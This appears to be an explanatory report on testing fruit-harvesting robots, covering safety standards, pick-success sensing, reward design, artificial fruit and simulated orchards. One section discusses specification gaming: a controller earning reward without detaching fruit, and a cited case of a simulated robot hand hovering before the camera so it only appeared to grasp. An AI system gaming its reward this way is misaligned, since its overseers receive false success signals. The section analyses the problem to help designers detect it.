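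Even those figures assume independent trials. Three hundred runs at one upright dummy on one sunny afternoon are very weak evidence of how the robot will behave around a kneeling picker at dusk. Fewer runs spread over many postures, kinds of clothing, light levels and leaf densities would be a better test.

The count also restarts after any change to the robot's program, because COVR then requires a new validation. This is awkward for detectors based on machine learning, which developers may want to retrain every season. Adding a second kind of sensor is an easier way to reduce the risk. If a camera and a laser scanner each missed 1 percent of people independently, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. In practice they would do worse, because thick leaves can hide a person from both.

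### Which standards and laws apply

The factory standard, ISO 10218-2, covers only part of a harvesting robot. According to ISO (2025), it does not cover mobility hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. It also excludes places open to the public, which would include a pick-your-own farm. A developer can use its formula for the arm but needs other rules for the platform's movement.

The safety requirements come mainly from ISO 18497:2024, which covers partially automated and autonomous farm machinery. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as design principles with guidance on verification and on what manufacturers must tell users about the remaining risks. The standard includes a test obstacle meant to represent a seated person. In the 2018 edition, which COVR follows, the obstacle is a water-filled, matte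 olive-green plastic cylinder with a smaller one on top, 80 cm tall in total.

A fixed obstacle, such as a green cylinder, makes results comparable but suits some sensors better than others. A laser scanner registers both the cylinder and a person as solid objects, but a camera system trained to recognise one might ignore the other.

Japan's test protocol uses the standard obstacle to represent both people and objects. France's adds a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows, and tests obstacle detection in a chamber with fog or rain. The French protocol is more convincing as a test of detecting people, and it includes a lying posture, which ARRNet's upright dummies don't cover.

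Protocols also need checking. Under COVR's instructions for analysing the data, a robot fails if its largest gap to the obstacle exceeds the limit. It should fail if its smallest gap is below the limit, because a large gap is safe. The blank form at the end correctly has a field for the minimum gap. COVR published the protocol for community feedback, and this error would be a good first one to report.

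In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive and covers "autonomous mobile machinery" for the first time. It applies from 20 January 2027, although Piovaccari and colleagues give the date as 14 January, which was later officially corrected. They report that autonomous machines with safety systems based on artificial intelligence count as high-risk and need official certification. On that reading, software that decides whether a person is in the way would trigger the requirement, but software that only finds apples would not. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that no internationally recognised certification process exists for autonomous farm machines, so manufacturers will have to prove safety without an agreed test.

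In MeSAPro, the Lincoln project, researchers described four scenarios in which robots help with the soft-fruit harvest, looked for the points where safety could fail in each, and worked out how to reduce each hazard. This kind of analysis can reveal dangers that a standard obstacle test misses, such as a person leaning over a robot to lift off a tray. The project's final report gives guidelines for farms where people and robots share a workspace.

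The team also set out to verify parts of the safety system formally, meaning by mathematical proof. In the notation of the Michigan State specification, a safety rule might read

G(Near → ○Stop)

where ○ means "at the next step". In words: whenever a person is too near, the robot must begin a protective stop at the next step. A proof can establish that the software always obeys this rule. It can't establish that Near is true every time a person is near, so the detection tests remain necessary.

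Accident records do not yet help much in judging robot safety. The University of York reports that farm workers make up 1 percent of the UK workforce but suffer 20 percent of workplace deaths. The deaths are from all causes, including falls and accidents with ordinary tractors. Comparing robots with conventional machines would require records of injuries and near misses involving robots, and of the hours people worked near them.

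### When the robot stops for nothing

A robot that stopped for every moving leaf could be very safe but useless for harvesting. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that separation monitoring added 11 percent to total production time in a factory trial, even though the system limited the delay by making the stop zone smaller when the robot moved more slowly.

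False alarms could reduce a robot's working time in an orchard. Suppose a detector checks ten images a second and wrongly reports a person in one of every 1,000. That makes 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the robot for ten seconds, the robot loses six minutes an hour, or a tenth of its working time.

Making the robot stop only after the detector has reported a person in three pictures in a row would remove many isolated false alarms. It would also add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, which increases the required separation distance in the hypothetical case by half a metre. If a developer makes this change without increasing the distance, the robot will be faster but less safe, and its harvesting results will show the gain in speed but not the loss of safety.

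*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* takes another route.

 

This 2026 paper tracks where people stand in a factory cell and uses the resulting map to propose new safety zones, which it compares with the old ones on cost, cycle time and space. The method suits a workplace with fixed stations. In an orchard, people move from tree to tree, so a map of their past positions would be poor at predicting where they are now.

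Operators, like developers, are tempted to weaken safety settings, and they have less information. Someone paid to fill bins has a good reason to shrink the stop zone or switch off a sensor when the robot keeps stopping. COVR recommends locking the controls so that only authorised people can change the safety settings, and having the robot limit itself to its tested speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires protection against unauthorised changes to these settings, including checksums, which reveal whether anyone has altered them.

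A lock makes tampering harder, but operators still have a reason to tamper if the robot stops needlessly. ARRNet's testers record false detections, but the stopping test sets no limit on them. Publishing the number of needless stops per hour alongside the detection rate would let a grower judge, before buying the robot, how often its operators will want to turn the protection down.

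## How does the robot judge whether a pick succeeded?

A robot that checks its own picks can record a failed pick as a success or a good pick as a failure. Either mistake changes what the arm does next, and it also changes the published success rate if developers take their results from the robot's log.

### Three pressure sensors

The Michigan State apple robot checks its picks by measuring air pressure. Zhu and colleagues placed one sensor in the air channel of each of its two arms and a third at the inlet of the vacuum machine. The robot reads the sensors 100 times a second. When an apple seals the suction cup, it blocks the incoming air, so the pressure in that arm's channel falls. If the seal breaks, air rushes in and the pressure rises again.

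The controller acts on this signal at two points in the cycle.

| When | Apple attached | No apple attached |
|---|---|---|
| After the half-turn that breaks the stem | Carry the apple back | Close the valve and recover |
| On the way back | Release the apple over the ramp | Close the valve and recover |

Closing the valve quickly matters because an open cup on one arm weakens the suction on the other. For the same reason, the second arm may start its grasp only when the first has finished or has an apple sealing its cup.

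The check on the way back is the more convincing of the two. After the half-turn, the cup can have a firm grip on an apple that is still attached to the tree, which Zhu and colleagues report sometimes happens when the stem is strong. Once the arm has pulled clear of the canopy, a cup that is still sealed almost certainly holds a detached apple.

The pressure sensors can detect a good seal but not bruises, a missing stem or a torn spur. About a third of the robot-picked apples in the team's storage test had no stem, and their pressure readings would have been the same as for an ordinary success. The sensors also can't detect whether the arm knocked down a neighbouring apple, or what happens to the fruit after release.

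Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the pressure check is wrong, or whether the 80.0 percent success rate comes from the pressure log or from someone watching. If it comes from the log, the rate includes the check's errors.

Counting every good seal as a successful pick would be a much bigger mistake. In *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot*, Kuga, Yokoue and colleagues (2026) tested a suction robot on 159 tomatoes in a commercial greenhouse. Suction succeeded on 68 percent of them (about 108), but the robot harvested only 45 percent (about 72), so it failed to harvest about a third of the tomatoes it gripped.

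### Force, touch, cameras and scales

Krueger and colleagues tested other sensors in a commercial apple orchard in Washington State. Their suction gripper combined a pressure sensor with strips that detect bending, a short-range distance sensor and a force sensor at the robot's wrist. They recorded 83 picks, of which 72 succeeded and 11 failed. Four people then watched the videos and marked when each apple came off or slipped.

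The team trained software to sort short stretches of sensor data into four states. The better of its two methods, a random forest that takes a vote among 100 decision trees, labelled 91.3 percent of the test stretches correctly.

| State | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Still picking | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| About to fail (the last second before a slip) | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Picked | 92.2% | 97.3% |
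| Failed | 94.9% | 89.1% |

When the software labelled a stretch "picked", it was right 92.2 percent of the time, and it recognised 97.3 percent of the stretches in which the robot had picked the apple.

Force was the best signal for confirming a pick, because the gripper takes the apple's full weight when the stem detaches. Bending and pressure gave the best warning of a slip. This suggests that the Michigan State robot, which judges picks by pressure alone, is better equipped to detect a lost apple than to confirm a pick.

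These error rates are less reliable than they look because they describe stretches of data rather than whole picks, and because Krueger and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the picks for the test. That left about eight apples, probably including one or two failed picks. Software that labeled every pick a success would have been right for 72 of the 83 picks, or 87 percent. Per-pick results from a test with many more failures would be more useful to anyone building a robot.

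Developers can tune touch sensing to give fewer false slip warnings, but it then misses more slips. In *Slip detection for compliant robotic hands using inertial signals and deep learning*, Cravetz, Vyas and colleagues (2025) put motion sensors in the fingertips of a flexible hand and tested it as it held household objects such as a soup can and a plastic cup, let them slip, and lost its grip on them. At a cautious setting, 93.1 percent of the slip warnings were correct, but the software recognised only 25.2 percent of the moments when an object was slipping. A more balanced setting gave an F1 score of 0.70.

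About 40 percent of the moments in the data were slips, so in 1,000 moments the cautious setting would catch about 101 of 400 slipping moments and raise seven or eight false alarms. A slip that lasts several moments gives the software several chances to detect it, so the software can catch a larger share of slips than of slipping moments.

Cameras have trouble during the pick because leaves and stems block the view, distance readings become noisy at close range, and cameras can't reliably detect the stem breaking. Krueger and colleagues give these reasons for using other sensors, but they don't report an error rate for cameras.

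A camera could be more useful once the arm has moved away, when the Michigan State robot already takes a new picture. If the cup came back empty and the apple is no longer where it was, the apple has probably fallen. Counting these cases would give a rough number of dropped apples, which the team's results don't include. The count could wrongly include apples that are still there but hidden by a leaf or a shifted branch.

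Weighing could confirm that the fruit arrived. The wrist sensor already registers the apple's weight, but only until release. A scale under the bin would have to detect about 200 grams in a load of several hundred kilograms on a shaking trailer. A small scale under the ramp would make more sense, because apples arrive there one at a time.

### What each mistake costs

A *false success* is a failed pick that the robot treats as successful. After one, the Michigan State arm would make an empty trip to the ramp, and its open cup would draw suction away from the other arm. The software might also remove the apple from its list of targets and leave it on the tree.

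A *false failure* is a good pick that the robot treats as failed. The controller closes the valve, so the arm drops a good apple. This is usually the more expensive mistake for the grower, who probably can't sell that apple fresh any more.

The two mistakes can also cancel out in the log. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, 800 apples come off properly, and the robot recognises good and failed picks at the same rates as the random forest recognised the "picked" and "failed" stretches. It would drop about 22 good apples and record about 22 failed picks as successes. The log would show the correct total of 800 successes, but only 778 apples would reach the bin. To find this error, someone has to compare the log with video attempt by attempt, or count the apples that arrive.

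### Deciding before the arm moves

Some robots assess their chance of a successful pick before acting. *Thinking before picking* (Sandle, 2026) described them on the news site Digital Journal in June 2026. The article is based on a paper by Takuya Fujinaga of Osaka Metropolitan University, published in *Smart Agricultural Technology* in October 2025.

Fujinaga's system uses image recognition and statistical analysis to estimate how easy a tomato will be to harvest and which direction the arm should approach from. The estimate is based on the tomato, the stems around it and whatever hides it from view. Osaka Metropolitan University's *RoboCrop* (2025) reports a success rate of 81 percent. About a quarter of the successes were tomatoes that the robot picked from the side after failing from the front.

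This suggests that 81 percent is a per-fruit rate, which counts a tomato as a success even if the robot needed more than one attempt. If so, out of 100 tomatoes, the robot picked about 61 without needing a second direction and 20 after switching to the side, and failed to pick the other 19. That makes at least 61 + (2 × 20) + 19 = 120 attempts, so the per-attempt rate was at most 68 percent.

The idea is promising, but the 81 percent result also doesn't show by itself how much the estimate helped, if at all. A robot that always tried the front, then the left, then the right would pick some of the same tomatoes without estimating anything. The announcement includes neither a comparison with such a robot nor the number of tomatoes in the test.

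A poor estimate doesn't have to mean giving up on the fruit. *GS-NBV* (2025) moves the camera until a simulated avocado looks pickable, using the score

picking score = visibility × (1 − share of the fruit's surroundings that is blocked)

Visibility is 1 if the camera can see the fruit and its stalk close together, and 0 otherwise. The fruit counts as pickable when the score exceeds 0.9. The paper calls this score the "success rate of fruit picking" from that view, but it measures only how clear the view is, so an avocado could pass and still have a stalk too tough to cut.

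### When it pays to decline

A robot can also leave difficult fruit for later or for a person. Fujinaga expects robots to pick the easy tomatoes and leave the hard ones to people. In *HarvestPoint-ACT*, a scheduler identifies the harvestable fruit and then selects one.

Skipping a hard apple makes sense while the arm has easier ones to pick. One cycle of a Michigan State arm takes 7.53 seconds, so each apple picked takes about 9 seconds of arm time on average if attempts have an 80 percent chance of success, and about 38 seconds if they have a 20 percent chance. But if the arm has run out of easy apples while the other arm is still busy, trying a hard one adds almost no time, though it may still damage the tree.

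*GDA-YOLO11* (Beldek, Sariyildiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good success rate per attempt can leave out many of the fruit a robot fails to pick. The robot was tested on real citrus fruit on an artificial tree, with 54 fruit at each of four levels of concealment. It picked 50 of the fully visible fruit and 12 of the most hidden. The gripper missed only three of the most hidden fruit. In the other 39 failures at that level, the software never found a usable outline to aim at.

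The robot succeeded on at least 12 of the 15 fruit it reached for, or 80 percent, but on only 22 percent of all the fruit. It didn't decline fruit on purpose, but a robot that did could report the same 80 percent, which would overstate its performance.

Such estimates are also hard to check for fruit the robot skips. If the software gives each apple in a group a 30 percent chance of coming off, about 30 percent of them should, but skipping them all leaves no data to test this. Developers could have the robot try a small random sample of the fruit it would normally skip, perhaps one in twenty, and publish how many it picked. If most of them came off, the robot would be too cautious.

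### A good box and a bad grip

Many developers judge their vision software without picking anything. They compare the box it draws around each fruit with a box that a person drew:

overlap score = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

This score is called *intersection over union*, or IoU. A detection often counts as correct if the score is at least 0.5. Average precision, a popular summary, then combines the number of fruit found with the number of false alarms.

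Seo and Oh (2024), in *Gripping Success Metric for Robotic Fruit Harvesting*, explain why this overlap score is a poor guide to gripping. Suppose a peach is 10 cm across and the software draws a box of the right size, but 2.5 cm too high. That box and the correct one share 75 cm² and together cover 125 cm², so the score is 0.6. A gripper with one finger on each side and 2 cm to spare would still close around the peach. If the box is instead 2.5 cm too far to the right, the score is also 0.6, but one finger hits the peach.

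One paper proposes a metric that places an imaginary gripper over the predicted box and checks whether the true box fits between its fingers. One detector tested on orchard photographs had an average precision of 86.3 percent at the 0.5 threshold. With a gripper that opened to 11 cm for a 10 cm apple, about 57 of 100 tries would have succeeded. Widening the opening to 13 cm would have raised that to 79.

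The problem applies to suction too. In laboratory tests, the Michigan State cup formed a seal when it was up to 1.5 cm off the apple's centre. A box 2.5 cm to one side of an 8 cm apple has an overlap score of 0.52. It would count as a correct detection, but the robot would aim the cup too far from the centre.

Seo and Oh's metric is a clear improvement but still a proxy. They tested it on images, without a robot, and it ignores distance, branches and slipping fruit. Opening the gripper wider always improves the score, but a real gripper that opens too wide hits the neighbouring fruit. Seo and Oh acknowledge this and limit the opening to twice the width of the box.

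Beldek and colleagues are more favourable to detection scores, concluding that the quality of the predicted outlines is a reliable proxy for picking success "in controlled environments". Across their four levels of concealment, average precision correlated with picking success with an R² of about 0.986, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit.

The team hung the fruit on the outside of the tree from fixtures that let go easily, so that only the vision could fail. The R² comes from only four points and shows only that hidden fruit is harder both to outline and to pick. A developer choosing between two detectors needs to know whether the one with the better score picks more fruit. The new software picked 134 of 216 fruit and the older version picked 132, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

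### One reward, term by term

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller tries movements, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for each. Training makes higher-reward movements more likely. The designer therefore defines success through the reward, and anything left out of it has no effect on training.

Williams and Polydoros (2025), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting*, publish their whole reward. Their controller learns to grasp the stem of one red strawberry among green ones:

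R = 8 × grasp + 4 × closeness + 1 × green + 2 × energy + 1 × smoothness

| Term | How the software calculates it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 if both fingers touch the red strawberry's stem and no other, otherwise 0 | Hold the right stem |
| Closeness | 1 − tanh(5 × distance to the picking point) | Approach the stem |
| Green | 1 − tanh(5 × total distance the green strawberries have moved) | Spare the unripe fruit |
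| Energy | Minus the size of the movement command | Avoid large movements |
| Smoothness | Minus the change from the previous command | Avoid jerky movements |

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows, so the closeness and green terms are near 1 when the distance is small.

This reward is better than many because it gives some weight to fruit that the robot isn't picking, but the weight is small. If distances are in metres, pushing five green strawberries 2 cm each subtracts about 0.46 points per time step, while holding the red one's stem adds 8. The term also measures how far the green fruit moves, not how hard the gripper hits it.

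The reward leaves out bruises on the red strawberry, pulling on the plant, and damage to leaves and stems. It doesn't cover people either. The controller can earn the full reward without detaching the strawberry or putting it in a container.

Williams and Polydoros also use the grasp term to count successes in simulation. An episode succeeds if the controller earns that term at any point. With the real robot, an operator decides, and grasping a green strawberry's stem counts as a failure. The real robot sometimes grasped a green one briefly before the red one, which would apparently still count as a success in simulation. This may partly explain why the real robot's success rate fell to 50 percent with five green strawberries, while the simulation showed no such decline.

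Other designers avoid some of these problems by limiting what the controller learns. In *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward covers only reaching the target, pointing the right way and moving smoothly, while fixed instructions handle the grasp and release. This prevents the controller from learning a false grasp, but also from learning a gentler one.

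A reward can penalize harm to the tree. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pruning robot that loses 0.01 points for hitting a small branch and 0.1 for hitting a trunk, post or wire. It also loses 0.1 points for every time step, to encourage speed. Before any weighting of the terms, the penalty for hitting a trunk is the same as for taking one extra time step. Harvesting teams could copy the idea, but they would need to base the penalties more on what a broken branch costs the grower.

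A controller trained to copy human demonstrations doesn't need a hand-written reward. It learns the demonstrator's habits, including careful ones that nobody thought to specify. It also copies any rough half-turns or careless pulls, so someone still has to inspect the fruit and the plant.

### Has a harvesting robot gamed its reward?

There seems to be no published case. The closest candidate is from Williams and Polydoros, who trained six controllers with two learning methods. Only one controller learned to grasp the stem, while the other five moved the gripper close to it but failed to take hold.

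The hovering is better described as a failure to learn than as specification gaming. A gripper that waits 1 cm from the picking point without disturbing anything earns about 4.8 points per time step, but holding the stem could earn almost 13, so these controllers were missing out on reward. Williams and Polydoros plausibly attribute this to the command that opens and closes the gripper, which is either on or off, while their learning methods suit gradual movements.

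Researchers have observed gaming in a similar task outside farming. In a case that Krakovna and colleagues collected for DeepMind, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A small change could create an incentive to hover in the strawberry task too. Suppose a designer ended each episode at the first successful grasp to save computing time. Hovering for all 300 time steps would earn about 1,440 points, while a prompt grasp would end the episode with a few hundred. A designer can check for this problem with a few lines of arithmetic before training.

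Learned success detectors carry a similar risk if developers use them as rewards. Nobody has reported training a harvesting arm with Krueger and colleagues' random forest as the reward, but an arm trained that way might learn to tug on a branch so that the forces resemble those of a freshly picked apple. A scale under the ramp, if kept out of the reward, would expose these false successes because no apples would arrive.

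## What can artificial fruit and simulated trees verify?

A controller that learns by trial and error may need thousands of tries, but an orchard offers few. Apples are ripe for only a few weeks a year, and a robot can't pick the same one twice. A badly planned movement can also tear off a limb and reduce the next year's crop, as Munn points out. Developers therefore do much of their testing on plastic fruit, fruit-shaped sensors and simulated trees.

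Real fruit also varies enough to hide the difference between two grippers. For *Robotic Fruits with Tunable Stiffness and Sensing*, Nadipineni, Pandiyan and colleagues (2026) pressed a small metal cylinder into six supermarket kiwifruit on the day they bought them. The average stiffness was 5.41 newtons per millimetre, with a standard deviation of 1.36, or a quarter of the average. Two teams with identical grippers could get different results because they bought different kiwifruit. Plastic fruit removes that problem, but a test on it can only check properties that the plastic shares with real fruit.

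### The UK strawberry test

ARRNet, the UK network behind the tests for detecting people, also has a test for picking, described in *Robot Arm* (2025). Plastic strawberries hang from a frame in a greenhouse or polytunnel. Red ones count as ripe and green ones as unripe. A magnet joins each strawberry's 4 cm stalk to a flexible wire, and the robot has to pull the fruit free and put it in a punnet on the ground.

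The robot must first show that it obeys a stop command. It then works through six arrangements and must pass each one before trying the next.

| Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| A0 | Ripe strawberries, spaced apart |
| A1 | Ripe and unripe strawberries, spaced apart |
| B | Pairs of ripe strawberries |
| C | Ripe strawberries partly surrounded by unripe ones |
| D | Pairs of ripe strawberries partly surrounded by unripe ones |
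| E | Ripe strawberries completely surrounded by unripe ones |

Each task has five trials with at most ten ripe strawberries each, so up to 50 targets in all. To pass, the robot must pick more than 95 percent of them, which is at least 48 if there are 50. It may not retrieve a strawberry it has dropped.

The robot also loses a point for each green strawberry it picks, which "counts as an additional missed target". It is unclear whether this also raises the total number of targets. Suppose a robot picks all 50 red strawberries and two green ones. If the total stays at 50, the score is 48 out of 50, or 96 percent, and the robot passes. If the total rises to 52, the score is 48 out of 52, or 92 percent, and the robot fails.

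The number of strawberries also affects how many misses the test allows. With four per trial there are 20 targets, and a single miss gives exactly 95 percent, which isn't enough. The robot therefore needs a perfect score when the tester hangs four or fewer per trial, but can miss two when the tester hangs ten.

With 50 targets, the test is strict if a robot takes it only once. If every pick is independent, a robot that picks 95 percent of strawberries has about a 54 percent chance of passing one task and a 2.5 percent chance of passing all six. A robot that picks 98 percent would pass all six only about 61 percent of the time. But ARRNet sets no limit on retakes. A robot that picks 90 percent has an 11 percent chance of passing a task, so its developer could expect to pass in about nine tries. Reporting the number of tries along with the result would solve the problem of unlimited retakes.

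### What the strawberry test leaves out

ARRNet's test doesn't include cutting, so teams must disable or remove any blade. Dogtooth's strawberry picker detaches fruit by cutting the stalk, so its team would have to test it without its blade. Leaving out cutting makes the test safer and the plastic fruit reusable, but a pass wouldn't show that such a robot can harvest a strawberry.

The test doesn't score damage either. A gripper could squeeze hard enough to crush a real strawberry and still get full marks. It could also push green strawberries aside roughly without lowering its score, as long as it didn't pick them.

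Testers compare the robot's time with a person's, but the acceptable ratio is still "TBD" and will be based on later data. The only time limit for now is ten minutes, which allows the robot a minute per strawberry if the limit applies to each trial.

The document also doesn't specify how strong the magnets should be. It cites measurements showing that a ripe strawberry comes off with a straight pull of about 14 newtons, or about 3 newtons if the pull bends the stalk, but it doesn't state which force the magnets should match. A weak gripper might therefore pass at one site and fail at another.

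The description of one task, "Mixed Ripe-Raw Strawberry Arrangement", contradicts its title by calling for ripe strawberries "with no raw strawberries". The title is clearly right, because every task except A0 is supposed to include green fruit. A tester who followed the description literally would repeat the first task, and the robot would face its first green strawberries later than planned. Specifications need testing too, and having two people set up each task from the text alone would probably have caught this mistake.

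The test is still useful because anyone can buy the materials and repeat it, and because it penalises picking unripe fruit, which most published success rates don't account for. But telling red plastic from green is much easier than judging a half-ripe strawberry, so the penalty tests whether the robot picks the right fruit from a cluster more than whether it can judge ripeness.

### Plastic oranges on magnets

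The mock-up in *HarvestPoint-ACT* (August 2026) has a narrower purpose, to compare ways of controlling the same arm. Magnets hold artificial oranges on an artificial citrus tree in a laboratory, so every orange takes the same pull to detach. The developers chose oranges because they stand out against leaves, which makes poor fruit detection less likely to determine the result.

Each of five methods made 25 attempts across the same four layouts. The developers' own method picked 22 oranges, or 88 percent. The other four usually reached the chosen orange but never picked it, because the gripper always closed before its fingers touched the fruit. Twenty-five attempts are enough to establish that the developers' method beat the others on this tree, but its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 percent.

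The comparison isn't quite even, though. The winning method receives the orange's position in space, calculated from a depth camera, while the other methods get only a colour image and the position of their own gripper. The developers attribute those methods' failures to the missing distance. Much of the gap may therefore come from knowing how far away the fruit is. A comparison with a method that also received depth would have been a better test.

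The timing rules also contradict the results. An attempt that hasn't finished within 10 seconds counts as a failure, yet successful attempts took 21.5 seconds on average, and even the least hidden oranges took 11.6 seconds. So the limit as described can't have applied to the winner's whole attempts. This probably didn't cause any of the rivals' failures, because they failed by closing too early.

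Artificial oranges can't bruise, but the developers could have counted signs of harm to the tree. They show the gripper dragging a leaf, which they acknowledge damages foliage, and knocking an orange off its magnet. They could easily have counted dragged leaves from video to get a first indication of how roughly the arm treats a canopy.

Both the fruit detector and the controller learned from demonstrations on this tree, with the oranges rehung in different places. The 88 percent was therefore measured on a familiar tree. The developers plan to test the robot in an orchard next.

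### Fruit with sensors inside

An artificial fruit can at least record how hard a gripper squeezes it. Junge, Pires and Hughes (2023), in *Lab2Field transfer of a robotic raspberry harvester*, built a silicone raspberry with a pressure sensor inside and a force sensor above it. They call it a *physical twin*, an artificial object that matches chosen mechanical properties of the real one. Two magnets hold the berry on, and a screw changes the gap between them so that it comes off at 1.4, 2 or 2.8 newtons.

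A person first picked the artificial raspberry ten times, and the team chose a typical recording as the target. For each magnet setting, the robot then picked the raspberry 75 times in 15 rounds of five, hanging it back up after each pick and adjusting its grip to match the person's peak squeeze. Because the fruit was artificial, these tests used up no real raspberries and didn't have to wait for summer.

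With the same settings, the robot then tried to pick 25 real raspberries. It picked 15 without damage and five more with minor damage, and its force readings had much the same shape as in the laboratory. When it also had to find and approach the berries by itself, it succeeded in four of seven attempts. Junge and colleagues trace two of the failures to a raspberry in a cluttered spot and the third to one beyond the arm's reach. The physical twin was a single berry hanging in the open, well within reach, so practice on it prepared the robot to squeeze and pull berries but not to deal with clutter.

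The kiwifruit version built by Nadipineni and colleagues changes its stiffness with air pressure. Their reported accuracy of 97 to 99 percent describes how closely the artificial fruit reached the stiffness they had set, not how closely it resembled a kiwifruit. Its stiffest setting, representing an unripe fruit, is 3 newtons per millimetre, but the real kiwifruit still averaged 3.89 after eight days of ripening. They acknowledge this limitation, and until they fix it, a grip that suits the artificial fruit may not suit the real one.

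Artificial fruit with realistic average properties can also mislead. *Compact robotic gripper with tandem actuation for selective fruit harvesting* describes a 2024 test with an artificial apple set to the median detachment force (16 newtons) and branch stiffness (455 newtons per metre) from real picks. At these values, the branch bends 3.5 cm (16 ÷ 455 = 0.035 m) before the apple comes off. But half of the real apples needed a pull of at least 16 newtons, so a gripper that only just passes this test could fail on many of them. A harder and more useful test would set the artificial apple to the force that detaches 95 percent of real apples.

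### An orchard in software

Plastic trees don't show what happens to wood. In *OrchardBench* (July 2026), Munn simulates apple trees whose branches bend and break. Each branch is a chain of rigid segments joined by springs, and the stiffness of each joint depends on the thickness of the wood:

stiffness = π × E × r⁴ ÷ (4 × segment length)

Here r is the radius and E measures how strongly the wood resists stretching. Because the radius enters to the fourth power, a twig half as thick bends 16 times as easily. A branch breaks when the bending load on it exceeds

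breaking load = wood strength × π × r³ ÷ 4

With the default strength of 50 megapascals, a twig 1 cm thick breaks at about 4.9 newton metres. An arm pushing with 20 newtons a quarter of a metre from the twig's base would break it. An apple comes off after a sustained pull of 14 to 23 newtons, while a lighter tug only bends the branch.

The main score is harvest completeness, the number of apples in the container divided by the number within the robot's reach. Like the harvest success rate, it doesn't reward a controller for skipping difficult fruit. Controllers are ranked by completeness only if they keep the numbers of snapped branches and dropped apples within set limits, b and d. This is a better definition of success than most field trials use, though it leaves out bruises. Munn doesn't give values for b and d, and those values could easily decide which controller wins.

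So far, Munn has tested one controller, which follows written rules. These are its averages over 18 simulated trees:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 41% |
| Harvest completeness | 12% |
| Apples delivered per tree | 2.4 |
| Apples dropped per tree | about 6 |
| Branches snapped per tree | about 0.2 |
| Pick cycle | 7.3 s |
| Apples delivered per minute | 1.9 |

A 7.3-second cycle would allow about eight apples a minute, but the robot delivers fewer than two because it spends much of its time searching, failing and recovering.

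The dropped apples are the most worrying result. Delivering 2.4 apples at a 41 percent success rate takes about six attempts. Three or four of those fail, yet about six apples drop from each tree. A failed attempt can drop only one target, so the robot must also have knocked down apples it wasn't trying to pick.

Simulation also allows experiments that would be impossible in an orchard. Munn varied the foliage on the same trees from no leaves to a dense canopy and left everything else unchanged. The share of detections that were actually apples fell from 98 to 81 percent, and the success rate per attempt fell from 47 to 34 percent.

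### What the simulated orchard can't show

According to Munn, nobody has compared how the simulated branches break with how real ones do, and the strength of living wood is estimated from dried wood. The stems respond to pulling but not to twisting, so the half-turn that the Michigan State robot uses to detach apples would have no effect in the simulation. No controller developed in the simulation has been tested on a real robot. Munn advises using the results to compare controllers within the simulator, not to predict performance in an orchard.

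Other simplifications are easier to miss. The leaves have no mass and don't collide with anything, so they can hide an apple but can't snag the arm the way a leaf on the artificial orange tree did. Apples and branches can't hit each other. The trees are 2.4 m tall to suit the arm, whereas modern orchard trees reach 3 to 3.5 m. The apples measure 4.8 to 7 cm to suit an 8 cm gripper, but real ones grow to about 9 cm.

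Even within the simulator, results can be compared fairly only if they come from the same trees. The success rate per attempt was 51 to 55 percent on bumpy ground and 41 percent on flat ground. Bumpy ground is unlikely to make apples easier to pick, so the two results probably come from different sets of trees, some easier than others.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a learned controller may also exploit such simplifications. In *OrchardBench*, it might learn to sweep through dense leaves because they offer no resistance. It would then score highly in simulation but drag foliage along with it on a real tree.

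### Peppers in simulation and on strings

*Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (Bhat, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University robot that holds the pepper with one arm and cuts the peduncle with the other. The team tested it in both settings. In simulation, it harvested 92.3 percent of the peppers.

The team then hung real green peppers on six artificial plants indoors. The robot harvested 30 peppers in 47 trials, or 64 percent, although the paper reports 61 percent. The error is probably unintentional, since it slightly understates the robot's success rate.

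In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the peduncle by a small vertical distance. If those 13 attempts had succeeded, the robot would have harvested 43 of 47 peppers, or 91 percent, almost exactly the rate in simulation, so this one kind of error accounts for nearly the whole gap. The simulation added random errors to the pepper's position, but apparently not the kind that made the real cutter miss.

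Bhat and colleagues explain that the strings holding the peppers made precise calibration especially important, so the testbed may have been harder than a real plant in this respect. It may have been easier in others, since nobody has yet tried the robot on living plants outdoors, where it is meant to work. The robot could do better or worse there than the 64 percent it achieved on the testbed.

The paper also gives the same average harvest time, 69.25 seconds, for the simulation and the testbed. Two separate sets of trials are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a second, so one figure was probably copied from the other. The conclusion mentions "minimal plant damage", although the plants were artificial and the results contain no measure of damage.

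### How far simulations overstate success

The pepper robot's drop of 28 percentage points is large but not exceptional. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests small general-purpose arms on household-style tasks, ran several controllers in matched simulated and real trials. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Only the simulated attempt succeeded in 57 of the matched pairs, and only the real attempt succeeded in 10.

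One controller put an object in a bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. The developers attribute most of the gap to the real bin, which was lighter and slid away more easily. The ranking of the controllers carried over to the real trials, so *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds and trusting the comparisons between controllers. That seems a sensible default for harvesting too, though nobody has tested it there with several controllers.

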